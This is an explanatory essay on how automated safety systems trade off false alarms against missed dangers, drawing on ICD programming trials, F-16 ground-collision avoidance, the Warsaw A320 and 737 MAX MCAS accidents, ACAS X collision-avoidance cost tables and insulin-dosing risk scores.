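A trial called MADIT-RIT tested that judgement. Researchers randomly assigned 1,500 patients, all at risk of a fatal rhythm, to three ways of programming the device, with about 500 patients in each group. The settings differed in how long the device waited before treating a fast heartbeat:

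| Programming | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | no treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The researchers followed the patients for 1.4 years on average. The American College of Cardiology's summary of the trial, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), reports that 4% of patients in the high-rate group and 20% in the conventional group received inappropriate treatment. Delayed programming reduced inappropriate treatment by a similar amount.

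Fewer patients also died. At any given time, the risk of death was 55% lower with high-rate programming than with conventional programming (95% confidence interval 15% to 76% lower). With delayed programming it was 44% lower, but the interval ran from 70% lower to 2% higher, so this difference could be due to chance.

Because the trial assigned the settings at random, the programming probably explains the difference in deaths between the high-rate and conventional groups. The mechanism is less clear. The American College of Cardiology called the results "hypothesis generating" and suspected that pacing, as well as shocks, might do harm. Two years later, *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter* (2014) still described the cause as incompletely evaluated. Boston Scientific, which makes these devices, paid for the trial.

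*Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* cites other evidence that shocks do harm. In an analysis of an earlier trial, MADIT II, inappropriate shocks were associated with a doubled risk of death. The paper lists several ways a shock could contribute, including weakening the heart muscle, setting off a new abnormal rhythm and releasing blood clots. But the shocks were not assigned at random, and patients with sicker hearts may simply have received more of them.

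Physicians seem to have misjudged both of the harms in the threshold rule. Needless treatment was probably more harmful than they had assumed, and missing a fast rhythm was often less harmful, at least at the lower rates. The new settings also reduced the number of appropriate treatments without making patients worse off, which suggests that many of the slower dangerous rhythms stop by themselves. Stuart, in *AHA*, quotes an editorial in which the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised physicians to wait for certainty before treating. He accepted that this would miss some important rhythms but argued that it would improve survival.

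### Later evidence and current settings

Another randomised trial, ADVANCE III, compared two rules for how many fast heartbeats the device must detect. The standard rule required 18 of the last 24 intervals between beats to be short, and the longer one required 30 of 40. Both are votes, with successive heartbeats in place of separate sensors. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that the longer rule led to fewer inappropriate shocks and no increase in fainting.

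A higher threshold may matter less when the device has better information. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks in single versus dual chamber* reanalysed the OPTION trial. Counting only shocks at 200 beats a minute or more, instead of 170, significantly reduced the share of patients with inappropriate shocks if their devices sensed one chamber of the heart, but made no difference if their devices sensed two. The second lead sits in an upper chamber, where many of the misleading rhythms start, so it helps the device distinguish them from dangerous ones. But the analysis was retrospective and did not test new settings on patients.

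Some physicians have set the threshold higher than the 200 beats per minute tested in MADIT-RIT. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rates above 220. About 2% a year received inappropriate treatment, symptomatic rhythms in the untreated range were rare, and no deaths were attributed to the programming. The registry had no comparison group, so it can't show that 220 is better than 200.

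Recommended settings have moved in the same direction. *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients*, a study of Japanese registry data, describes the change after 2012. Devices had generally begun treatment at 150 to 170 beats a minute. The newer advice was to start prompt treatment at a limit set between 200 and 250, and either to wait 60 seconds or only to monitor when the rate was between 170 and that limit. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* puts inappropriate shocks under modern programming at 7% over four years.

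The new advice doesn't automatically change devices already in use. According to the paper on reprogramming, many more patients carry a device from before the trials than receive a new one each year. Until someone reprograms these older devices, their settings will reflect an estimate of the two harms that the evidence no longer supports.

### When the costs change and the setting doesn't

A trip threshold that is right on average can be wrong on a particular day. Suppose a needless reactor trip usually does 1 unit of harm, and failing to trip when there is real danger does 999. The protection system is therefore set to trip when the probability of danger reaches 0.001. One winter evening, the grid is so short of power that a needless trip would do 20 units of harm. The right threshold that evening is 20 ÷ (20 + 999), or about 0.02, but the setting is still 0.001. If the probability of danger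 is 0.01, the system will trip, even though the expected harm from tripping is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 units, about twice the 0.01 × 999 ≈ 10 units expected from waiting.

How much this matters depends on how often the evidence falls between the two thresholds. If real faults quickly move the reading from clearly harmless to clearly dangerous, a fixed setting loses very little. It loses a lot where readings stay between the thresholds and the consequences vary widely, as seems to be true of fast heart rhythms. One patient may faint within seconds and get hurt, while another hardly notices a rhythm that would have stopped without treatment. The paper on unnecessary ICD therapy criticizes current settings for relying mainly on heart rate to judge whether the circulation is failing, although many other factors matter.

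Its proposed remedy is to let patients confirm through a mobile app whether they need the treatment. A patient who can answer is conscious, which heart rate alone can't establish. The device would still follow a preset rule, but with an extra measurement that tracks the harm of waiting.

Designers could in principle do the same for a reactor by sending it a signal about the state of the grid and preparing a second trip setting for evenings when power is short. The signal would have to be reliable, because a false report of a shortage would make the protection slower to act in a real emergency.

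## Fixed priorities and interlocks

The threshold rule needs a ratio between two harms. Designers who can't agree on a ratio, or who refuse to trade one harm against the other, can rank their aims instead. In a strict priority order, the controller first discards every option that fails the highest aim, then uses the lower aims to choose among the rest. No gain on a lower aim can make up for failing a higher one. HSE applies this kind of rule when it refuses to let cost-benefit analysis justify an intolerable risk.

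Suppose engineers are choosing between two versions of a system that pulls aircraft away from the ground. One version acts only if its own sensors pass a check, and the other acts regardless. Over the life of a fleet, the engineers expect these numbers of crashes:

| Version | Crashes it causes | Crashes it fails to prevent | Sum, all crashes equal | Sum, caused crashes count five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
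| With checks | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Without checks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

A weighted sum favours the version without checks unless a caused crash counts more than eight times as much as an unprevented one. A strict order with "cause no crashes" at the top favours the version with checks, even if the other version would prevent a thousand more crashes. In this example, the strict order leads to seven extra crashes. To defend it, the engineers must argue that causing a crash is far worse than failing to prevent one, or that they don't trust the table's figures. Distrust is often reasonable, because a machine that skips its checks can fail in ways nobody has estimated.

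Taken literally, a priority order that puts "cause no crashes" first would exclude every design, because no real machine has zero chance of doing harm. Designers therefore replace it with a limit, such as one crash in a set number of flight hours. Only designs that meet the limit are then compared on their benefits, so a design that narrowly misses it is rejected however large its benefits are.

### Ground avoidance in the F-16

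Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of the aircraft.

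FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* describes an open-source ground collision avoidance system for slower aircraft. The computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an escape manoeuvre now, using its position, speed, bank angle, weight and the wind. It draws a circle around each point on that path to allow for uncertainty, and uses a digital map to find the highest ground inside the circle. It then adds a buffer of a couple of hundred feet for errors in the map, the position and the prediction. If the escape path would pass 150 feet above a ridge and the buffer is 200 feet, the aircraft needs to escape now.

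The computer does not start the manoeuvre if it detects a fault or signs that the aircraft is landing. Otherwise, an F-16 rolls its wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times their normal weight. The pilot can override the manoeuvre.

Because the computer tests the escape path and not the current one, a steep dive doesn't trigger it by itself. It acts only when the last good chance to pull out is about to pass, by which time an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. How late that moment comes depends on how hard the aircraft can pull. At constant speed v, the height an aircraft loses while levelling out of a dive at angle θ is

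height lost = (v² ÷ g) × ln[(n − cos θ) ÷ (n − 1)],

where g is the acceleration of gravity and n is the strength of the pull in multiples of g. At 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, a 5 g pull uses about 130 metres and a 2 g pull about 510. The gentler aircraft has to begin its escape much higher, where the pilot may still have everything under control.

### Why avoiding the ground comes last

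The system's purpose is to avoid the ground, yet its designers rank that aim third. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* gives the order, which the F-16 version also uses:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

"Do no harm" is the first priority because the system has enough control over the aircraft to cause the crash it is meant to prevent. If the sensors are wrong about which way is up, an automatic pull-up could fly a working aircraft into the ground. When the computer can't verify which way is up, it does nothing, which leaves the pilot no worse off than without the system.

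The case for ranking nuisance prevention second, above recovering the aircraft, is less obvious. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) likewise uses this order. The reason is the one Ye gave for bypassed safety functions: pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, and lose its protection. An unwanted pull-up can also disorient the pilot. The order therefore serves the third aim, recovering the aircraft, over the life of the fleet, even though the system misses some rescues on particular flights. If the only concern is that pilots will switch the system off, though, designers could arrive at much the same system by using a weighted sum that included that effect. The case for strict ranking is stronger for "do no harm".

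According to Air Combat Command, the automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure in testing that ended in 2010. It entered service in 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin, another of the developers, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because the two lists date from different times. Both lists have one more pilot than aircraft because one aircraft had two people in it.

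Each "save" is a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. The Air Force Safety Center reviews the flight data before confirming one, which can take three months, according to Asia Times. Some saves are in little doubt. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes cockpit video of a rescue in which the pilot had passed out.

The FAA VAIL Project also claims that the F-16 has had no crash of this type in more than eight years with the system. One possible exception is an F-16C that crashed into a Michigan forest at night in December 2020, killing its pilot (U.S. Air Force, *Aircraft Accident Investigation*, 2021). The crash counts against the system only if the aircraft had a working Auto GCAS.

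Other losses show a drawback of the ranking. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* covers the crash of an F-16C on a training flight at Osan Air Base in South Korea on 6 May 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a partial electrical failure began 11 seconds after take-off and, within half a minute, disabled both the navigation system and Auto GCAS. The magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) describes another F-16 that lost its main and backup navigation in bad weather that December. The pilot ejected safely. A ground avoidance system without a reliable position has to stay inactive under "do no harm". But losing navigation in cloud can easily disorient the pilot, so the protection can disappear when the pilot most needs it.

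### Adapting it to light aircraft

Small civil aircraft have the same kinds of accidents, but their autopilots are gentler and generally pull less than 2 g. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes a way to approve the system for single-engine aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the study but has not adopted it as policy.

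A light aircraft may be unable to climb over a ridge that it could easily turn away from. The open-source version therefore predicts three escapes (climbing straight ahead, to the left and to the right). It acts only once all three would pass too close to the ground, and then flies the one that stayed clear longest. This delay reduces nuisance activations. LeClair and colleagues found that several escapes may make hard pulls much less necessary than engineers had thought.

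They measure the overall benefit with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = collisions with the system ÷ collisions without it

Collisions that occur with the system in use include those outside its design scope, those it tries and fails to prevent, and those it causes. Suppose 100 aircraft would crash without the system. A version that leaves 15 of those crashes and causes none has a ratio of crashes with the system to crashes without it of 0.15. Another version that leaves 7 and causes 3 has a ratio of 0.10, which looks better. The ratio is a weighted sum that counts unprevented and caused crashes equally, so it doesn't put "do no harm" first.

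LeClair and colleagues restore the priority by setting separate limits for each kind of failure. The system could fail to clear terrain at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Faulty activations that create a danger of collision could happen at most once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 hours in cruise. They took these figures from the rules for systems that keep aircraft apart, and the newest of those systems choose their advice using weighted penalties. The limit near airports is ten times the rate that American guidance usually allows for hazardous failures in such aircraft.

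They defend looser standards on the grounds that the aircraft is already likely to crash when the system intervenes. This is a good argument for tolerating failed rescues, but it doesn't apply to faulty activations, which by definition happen to aircraft that were not about to crash. They do ask for faulty activations to be rarer.

The evidence comes from 53 test flights totalling 61.3 hours. The experimental system caused few nuisances and avoided the terrain in recreations of real accidents, but the flights also exposed critical deficiencies in its software. Even a perfect record would have proved little about the limits, because with no faults in 61.3 hours the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 61.3, or one fault in 20 hours, at 95% confidence. Demonstrating a rate of one in 100,000 hours would take around 300,000 faultless hours. The paper therefore calls for large numbers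 of randomised simulations, though these can reveal only the kinds of error they include.

### Interlocks: the landing at Warsaw

An interlock prevents an action until certain conditions hold. For example, an interlock in a microwave oven keeps it from running with the door open. LeClair and colleagues mention that crashes with the landing gear down are outside their system's scope. An interlock keeps the system from acting when the gear is down, because a landing aircraft approaches the ground on purpose.

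An interlock can fail by permitting a dangerous action or by blocking a needed one. Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard, experienced the second kind of failure at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

An A320 slows down on the runway with ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift, with thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards, and with wheel brakes. Using the spoilers or reversers in this way during flight could cause a crash, so the computers released them only when the aircraft appeared to be on the ground:

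| Device | Condition | Time after the right wheels touched |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main landing-gear legs carry at least 6,300 kg, or the wheels on both turn faster than 72 knots | Fully open after 11 seconds |
| Thrust reversers | Both legs are compressed | Full reverse power after 14 seconds |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both sides turn fast enough | Working after about 13 seconds |

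The crew had heard warnings of sudden wind changes and added speed, as their manual advised. They also had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot banked right to counter what he believed was a crosswind, and the right wheels touched the wet runway 770 metres from its start, with the aircraft moving about 20 knots faster than normal. The left landing gear did not register a landing until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

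During those nine seconds the aircraft met neither condition for opening the spoilers. At that speed the wings still held up much of its weight, so the left landing gear leg was not compressed enough. The wheels were probably skimming on a film of water, which would have kept them from spinning up. Opening the spoilers would have put more weight on the wheels, but the interlock kept them closed until enough weight was already on the wheels.

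Requiring both landing gear legs to agree is a two-out-of-two vote, with the usual bias towards missed actions. The alternative wheel-speed test should have compensated for this, but high speed and a wet runway could make both tests fail at once, as in a common-cause failure.

The aircraft left the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two people died. The commission calculated that the aircraft, at the braking it achieved, needed about 310 metres more to stop. It had covered 755 metres between first touching the runway and the release of the spoilers and reversers. Earlier braking might therefore have kept it on the runway, although an aircraft brakes poorly while its wings still carry much of its weight.

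The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, since the crew could still have abandoned the landing, but added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes. The crew had no way to override the interlock, and the commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. An override would add a risk, because a pilot could use it in the air by mistake.

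### MCAS: acting again and again on one sensor

The automation at Warsaw blocked an action the pilots needed, whereas software in the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly took an action its pilots were trying to stop. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) seemed too high, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

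On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain involving Boeing 737*. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed about six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019.

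The official report on the Lion Air crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, lists nine contributing factors. One of them, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, is that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. According to the Los Angeles Times' account of the investigation, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), a repair company had miscalibrated that sensor while refurbishing it. The aircraft had a second sensor, but MCAS did not compare the two.

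MCAS also reset after the pilots countered it, and pushed the nose down again if the reading was still high. FAA (2020), the regulator's review of the aircraft, lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of control MCAS had over the stabiliser as three separate safety issues. These issues compound each other. For example, even if each command moves the stabiliser by only 2 units and the pilots undo 1.5 before the next one, ten such cycles leave it 5 units out of position.

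Boeing's safety analysis had treated the pilots as the remaining protection. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming pilots would respond to a change within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer. The investigators concluded that this assumption and the repeated activations were inconsistent with rating the hazard as only "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". As with safety integrity levels, a lower hazard rating requires less reliable protection.

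The redesign changed all three features. According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, MCAS now compares readings from both sensors before activating, activates only once, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract with the control column alone. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* adds that the regulator required an alert to warn pilots when the sensors disagree.

Requiring the sensors to agree means accepting more missed actions in return for fewer harmful ones, the same priority Auto GCAS already followed. Capping the system's authority limits the damage even if both sensors are wrong in the same way, which a better vote can't do. Drawing on the FAA's review, LeClair and colleagues proposed that designers must not only show that a safety system prevents crashes but also look for crashes it could cause.

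### When the signal no longer matches the condition

A priority order or an interlock becomes inadequate when its signal stops matching the condition it stands for. The designers used the weight on a landing-gear leg to indicate whether the aircraft was on the runway, and MCAS used one sensor's reading in place of the true angle of attack. Auto GCAS can use lowered landing gear as a sign that the pilot means to land. If a pilot has lowered the gear and is descending towards an unseen hill, the interlock treats the descent as a landing and Auto GCAS does not intervene.

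The remedy depends on why the signal no longer matches the condition it stands for. The Lion Air sensor gave a false reading, which a comparison with the second sensor could have exposed. At Warsaw the sensors seem to have been correct, since the left landing gear was carrying too little weight. More sensors of the same kind would have given the same reading, and a self-check would have found no fault.

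Measuring height above the ground might have helped. The flight recorder shows that the A320's radio altimeter read zero as soon as the right wheels touched, but it also read 2 feet for one second during the nine-second delay and minus 2 feet at times later in the landing roll. A rule based on this reading alone could open the spoilers while the aircraft was still floating just above the runway.

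## Cost functions computed in advance: aircraft collision and insulin dosing

The interlock at Warsaw depended only on the readings at that moment. When two aircraft are converging, the best advice to a pilot also depends on where both could be in half a minute and on what advice will still be possible then. A computer can take this into account by using a cost function to work out beforehand which action has the lowest expected cost in every situation it has been given.

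The best-documented example is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the FAA began developing in 2009. It is the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger and cargo aircraft carry worldwide. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, issue a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off.

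TCAS follows written rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, and if they come too close, it compares a climb with a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest advisory that gives enough. Engineers spent decades adding exceptions to these rules. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, admit that nobody remembers the justification for some of them. The latest version took nearly six years, although it contained only a few changes.

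### States, actions and costs

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions under uncertainty. The model consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the costs. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the aircraft got there.

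*Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) defines a state by five quantities: the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they could collide, and the current advisory together with the pilot's response to it. Dividing each quantity into steps gives about 15 million states. There are eleven actions, including giving no advice.

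*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how the model uses probabilities to represent what people might do. The other aircraft's vertical speed changes at random, and the pilot's reaction time is also random. A pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting to respond in each second.

Asmar and Kochenderfer's main costs are these:

| Event | Cost |
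|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First alert | 0.0025 |
| Reversing an advisory, such as from climb to descend | 0.008 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Weakening an advisory | 0.001 |

In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. In the table, one such event counts as much as 400 alerts. Katz and colleagues put the chance that it is an actual collision below 1 in 10, so an actual collision counts as much as more than 4,000 alerts.

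### Working backwards from the collision

The computer finds the best action for each state by dynamic programming, which starts at the end of the encounter and works back. At the moment of closest approach there is nothing left to decide, so the cost of each state is known: 1 for a near-collision and 0 otherwise. One second earlier, the computer takes each action in turn, adds its immediate cost to the average cost of the states it could lead to, and keeps the lowest result. It then uses those results to do the same for the second before. In symbols,

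J_k(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × J_(k−1)(s′)],

where J_k(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with k steps left, C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′.

A small example that can be worked by hand shows the method. It uses the published costs but invented probabilities. Two aircraft are at the same height, and two decisions remain. By the second decision, the other aircraft will have drifted above or below, with equal probability.

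The calculation begins with the second decision:

| Situation at the second decision | Best action | Cost of the action | Chance of near-collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisory yet | Alert, away from the other aircraft | 0.0025 | 0.0010 | 0.0035 |
| Already descending, other aircraft above | Continue | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Already descending, other aircraft below | Reverse to a climb | 0.0080 | 0.0015 | 0.0095 |

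In the first row, giving no advice would leave a 1% chance of a near-collision, a cost of 0.01, so alerting is better. In the last row, continuing to descend would leave a 5% chance, a cost of 0.05, so a reversal is better despite its high cost.

Now the first decision can use these totals. Waiting costs nothing immediately and leads to the first row, for a total of 0.0035. Telling the pilot to descend costs 0.0025 at once, then 0.0001 or 0.0095 with equal probability:

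0.0025 + ½ × 0.0001 + ½ × 0.0095 = 0.0073.

Waiting is therefore the better choice (a climb gives the same result as a descent, by symmetry), even though it carries a higher risk of a near-collision, 10 in 10,000 against 8. Avoiding an even chance of having to reverse outweighs the extra 2 in 10,000. If a reversal cost less than 0.0004, the computer would advise the descent immediately.

The real calculation has many more steps, but *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that an ordinary desktop computer did it in about ten minutes and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. The equipment on the aircraft looks up costs in this table once a second. Because its sensors are imprecise, it averages the costs over several states the aircraft might be in, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

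### Why the best advice is sometimes none

As in the two-step example, the best action in the full table is often to wait. When both aircraft are level and at nearly the same height, this means delaying the alert until it becomes clear which one will end up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS has no such delay. A threshold on the probability of danger, like the one-step rule for trips, would not produce the delay either, because it compares acting now with never acting.

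The table can also give no advice when a collision is seconds away. In a simplified version where pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond, an alert with four seconds left can't change the outcome. The expected cost of a near-collision is the same with or without the alert, and alerting adds 0.0025, so doing nothing has the lowest expected cost.

Withholding a late alert would be hard to defend to the passengers if the pilot had any chance of reacting faster than assumed. The real model corrects the assumption by allowing a range of pilot delays, which makes later alerts worthwhile. With the published costs, an alert is worth giving once it lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than 1 in 400. Below that, the system can still withhold a warning that has a slight chance of helping.

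### Adjusting the weights

None of the costs came from measuring how bad a reversal is for a pilot. In their 2010 report, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues consider a simpler cost function, in which an alert costs λ and a near-collision costs 1. They note that people may find it hard to think in relative costs, and suggest choosing whichever λ gives the desired level of safety. Designers then judge the behaviour first and find a number that produces it, which reverses the usual order.

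*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how a team tuned the costs for ACAS X. Over fifteen months, the team produced nine versions of the table. They tested each one on millions of simulated encounters, based on nine months of American radar data, and on more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had given an advisory. They compared the results with those of TCAS, listed what was unsatisfactory, changed the relevant costs and computed a new table. ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

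The first version was safer than TCAS, but pilots would probably have hated it because it reversed its advice nearly five times as often. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still did not resolve the conflict. The team raised the cost of a reversal and effectively banned any further reversal in the same encounter by giving it an infinite cost.

The first three versions also gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more disruptive ones, which tell a pilot to start climbing or descending. The engineers raised the general cost of an alert and added a cost that grew with the difference between the aircraft's vertical speed and the advised speed. Later versions more often told pilots to level off, which many were about to do anyway.

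Holland and colleagues measure safety with the same kind of risk ratio as the light-aircraft study, but count near-collisions instead of collisions. They separate induced near-collisions, which the system causes, from unresolved ones, which would happen either way:

| Near-collisions | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Induced | 1.62% | 0.809% |
| Unresolved | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| Total | 3.60% | 1.48% |

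(The two TCAS figures add up to 3.52%, a discrepancy the paper doesn't explain.)

For every 10,000 near-collisions that would occur with no system, about 360 would occur with TCAS and 148 with ACAS X. ACAS X itself causes 81 of those 148. That is half as many as TCAS causes, but more than half of the near-collisions that remain. The F-16's ground-avoidance system puts "do no harm" above everything else, whereas ACAS X's cost function assigns a cost of 1 to a near-collision whether or not the system caused it. According to Holland and colleagues, analysts usually give more attention to near-collisions caused by the system, but they do so when they review the results.

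The paper's abstract and summary table give a 59% overall reduction in alerts with ACAS X, but its results section gives 50%. Either figure is a large improvement, since more than 80% of recorded TCAS alerts occurred during normal operations. The final alert rates come from the same recorded encounters that guided the tuning, so rates on new traffic could be higher.

ACAS X did slightly worse than TCAS on one measure. It strengthened its advice 6% more often, because it starts with the gentlest advisory that should work and strengthens it if the aircraft keep converging. The team accepted this despite the rule that ACAS X should match TCAS on every measure. Their decision depended on a judgement about what pilots would tolerate, which the optimisation could not provide.

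### Überlingen, and pilots who don't follow the advice

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, which would have separated them. But an air traffic controller had told the first crew to descend, and they followed the controller. The second crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

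TCAS predicted separation by assuming that pilots would follow its advisories. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues (2012), it could have prevented the collision by detecting that one crew was not complying and issuing the other an advisory to climb. Its rules did not allow that reversal. Engineers later changed them to cover this situation, and pilot procedures now give a resolution advisory priority over a controller's instructions.

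ACAS X relies less on cooperation, because its table is computed as if the other aircraft had no collision avoidance system and could make any manoeuvre, with large ones less likely than small ones. If the other aircraft does have a system, the two exchange messages so that they don't choose the same direction. When both choose at once, the aircraft with the lower identification number keeps its choice.

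Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated two aircraft carrying the same system, with one pilot responding two seconds later than normal or not at all. The ranges cover cases in which the uncooperative pilot was in the aircraft with priority and cases in which that pilot was in the other one.

| Pilots' response | Risk ratio, TCAS | Risk ratio, ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 0.88% | 0.33% |
| One two seconds late | 1.15–1.25% | 0.74–0.80% |
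| One does not respond | 5.1–7.4% | 2.9–3.8% |

ACAS X was safer throughout, but it was more sensitive than TCAS to late pilot responses. Two extra seconds of delay more than doubled the risk with ACAS X, while the risk with TCAS rose by about a third. A table optimised for one pattern of pilot behaviour loses some of its advantage when pilots behave differently. Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest using longer delays when computing the table.

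Early simulations of ACAS X sometimes went wrong because the system on one aircraft reversed its advice to the pilot before it could detect that the other aircraft was already getting out of the way. The engineers blocked the system on the aircraft with priority from reversing its advice for ten seconds after receiving a conflicting message, if the other aircraft was within 200 feet vertically. This cut the risk ratio from 0.59% to 0.33% with normal pilots, but raised it from 2.49% to 2.89% when the other pilot ignored the advice.

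On those figures, the block is worthwhile unless the other pilot ignores the advice in at least about 40% of encounters. The block is probably the right choice, but it makes the system slower to do what was needed at Überlingen.

### Later testing and deployment

Engineers also tested ACAS X in real aircraft. Katz and colleagues describe two flight-test campaigns during development, with 279 scripted encounters, followed by nine months of ordinary flying across the United States. The ordinary flying led to changes in how the system tracks aircraft and in its traffic alerts, the earlier warnings that draw a pilot's attention to another aircraft.

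Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used a learning program that controlled the random events in a simulator to search for the most probable sequence ending in a near-collision. They wanted probable sequences because almost no system can prevent a collision if another aircraft swerves into the way at the last moment. They tested prototypes with two and three aircraft, looked for cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't, and reported what they found to the developers. This method can find failures that random simulation would take far too long to reach, but it relies on the simulator's probabilities to determine which ones are likely.

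ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, now has international standards and a route to approval in the United States and Europe. FlightGlobal reports that European Union rules in force since 10 March 2025 let aircraft above 5.7 tonnes, or with more than 19 passenger seats, carry either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS. Both systems will therefore be in use for years. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's simulations, encounters between an aircraft with ACAS Xa and one with TCAS had risk ratios of 0.29% to 0.37%, much lower than the 0.88% for two aircraft with TCAS.

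Other versions are for drones, helicopters and small aircraft. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, notes in its guide to these systems that none of the forthcoming versions had approval for European airspace at the time of publication. The need for a helicopter version became more obvious in January 2025, when a regional jet and an American army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. TCAS worked as intended, according to Katz and colleagues, but did not prevent the accident. A bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 would direct the FAA to modernise collision avoidance and require it on selected aircraft and helicopters. The bill last progressed on 14 April, according to congress.wiki (2026).

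### Insulin: two harms on different timescales

Automated insulin delivery applies the same idea to a slower process. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to supply it themselves. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. In most systems, users still have to enter their meals.

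Too much insulin can cause low glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures or unconsciousness within hours. Too little lets glucose rise, which mostly causes damage over years, although a severe shortage can cause a dangerous build-up of acids called ketoacidosis within a day. A controller can't remove insulin once the pump has delivered it, and the insulin keeps working for hours. Designers therefore set the controller to guard against low glucose more strongly than high.

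A scale that Boris Kovatchev and colleagues published in 1997 puts numbers on this difference. For a glucose level G in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the risk score is

10 × [1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)]².

The score is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises on either side, faster below than above. Levels of 50 and 250 both score about 22, so being 62 below the best value is as bad as being 138 above it.

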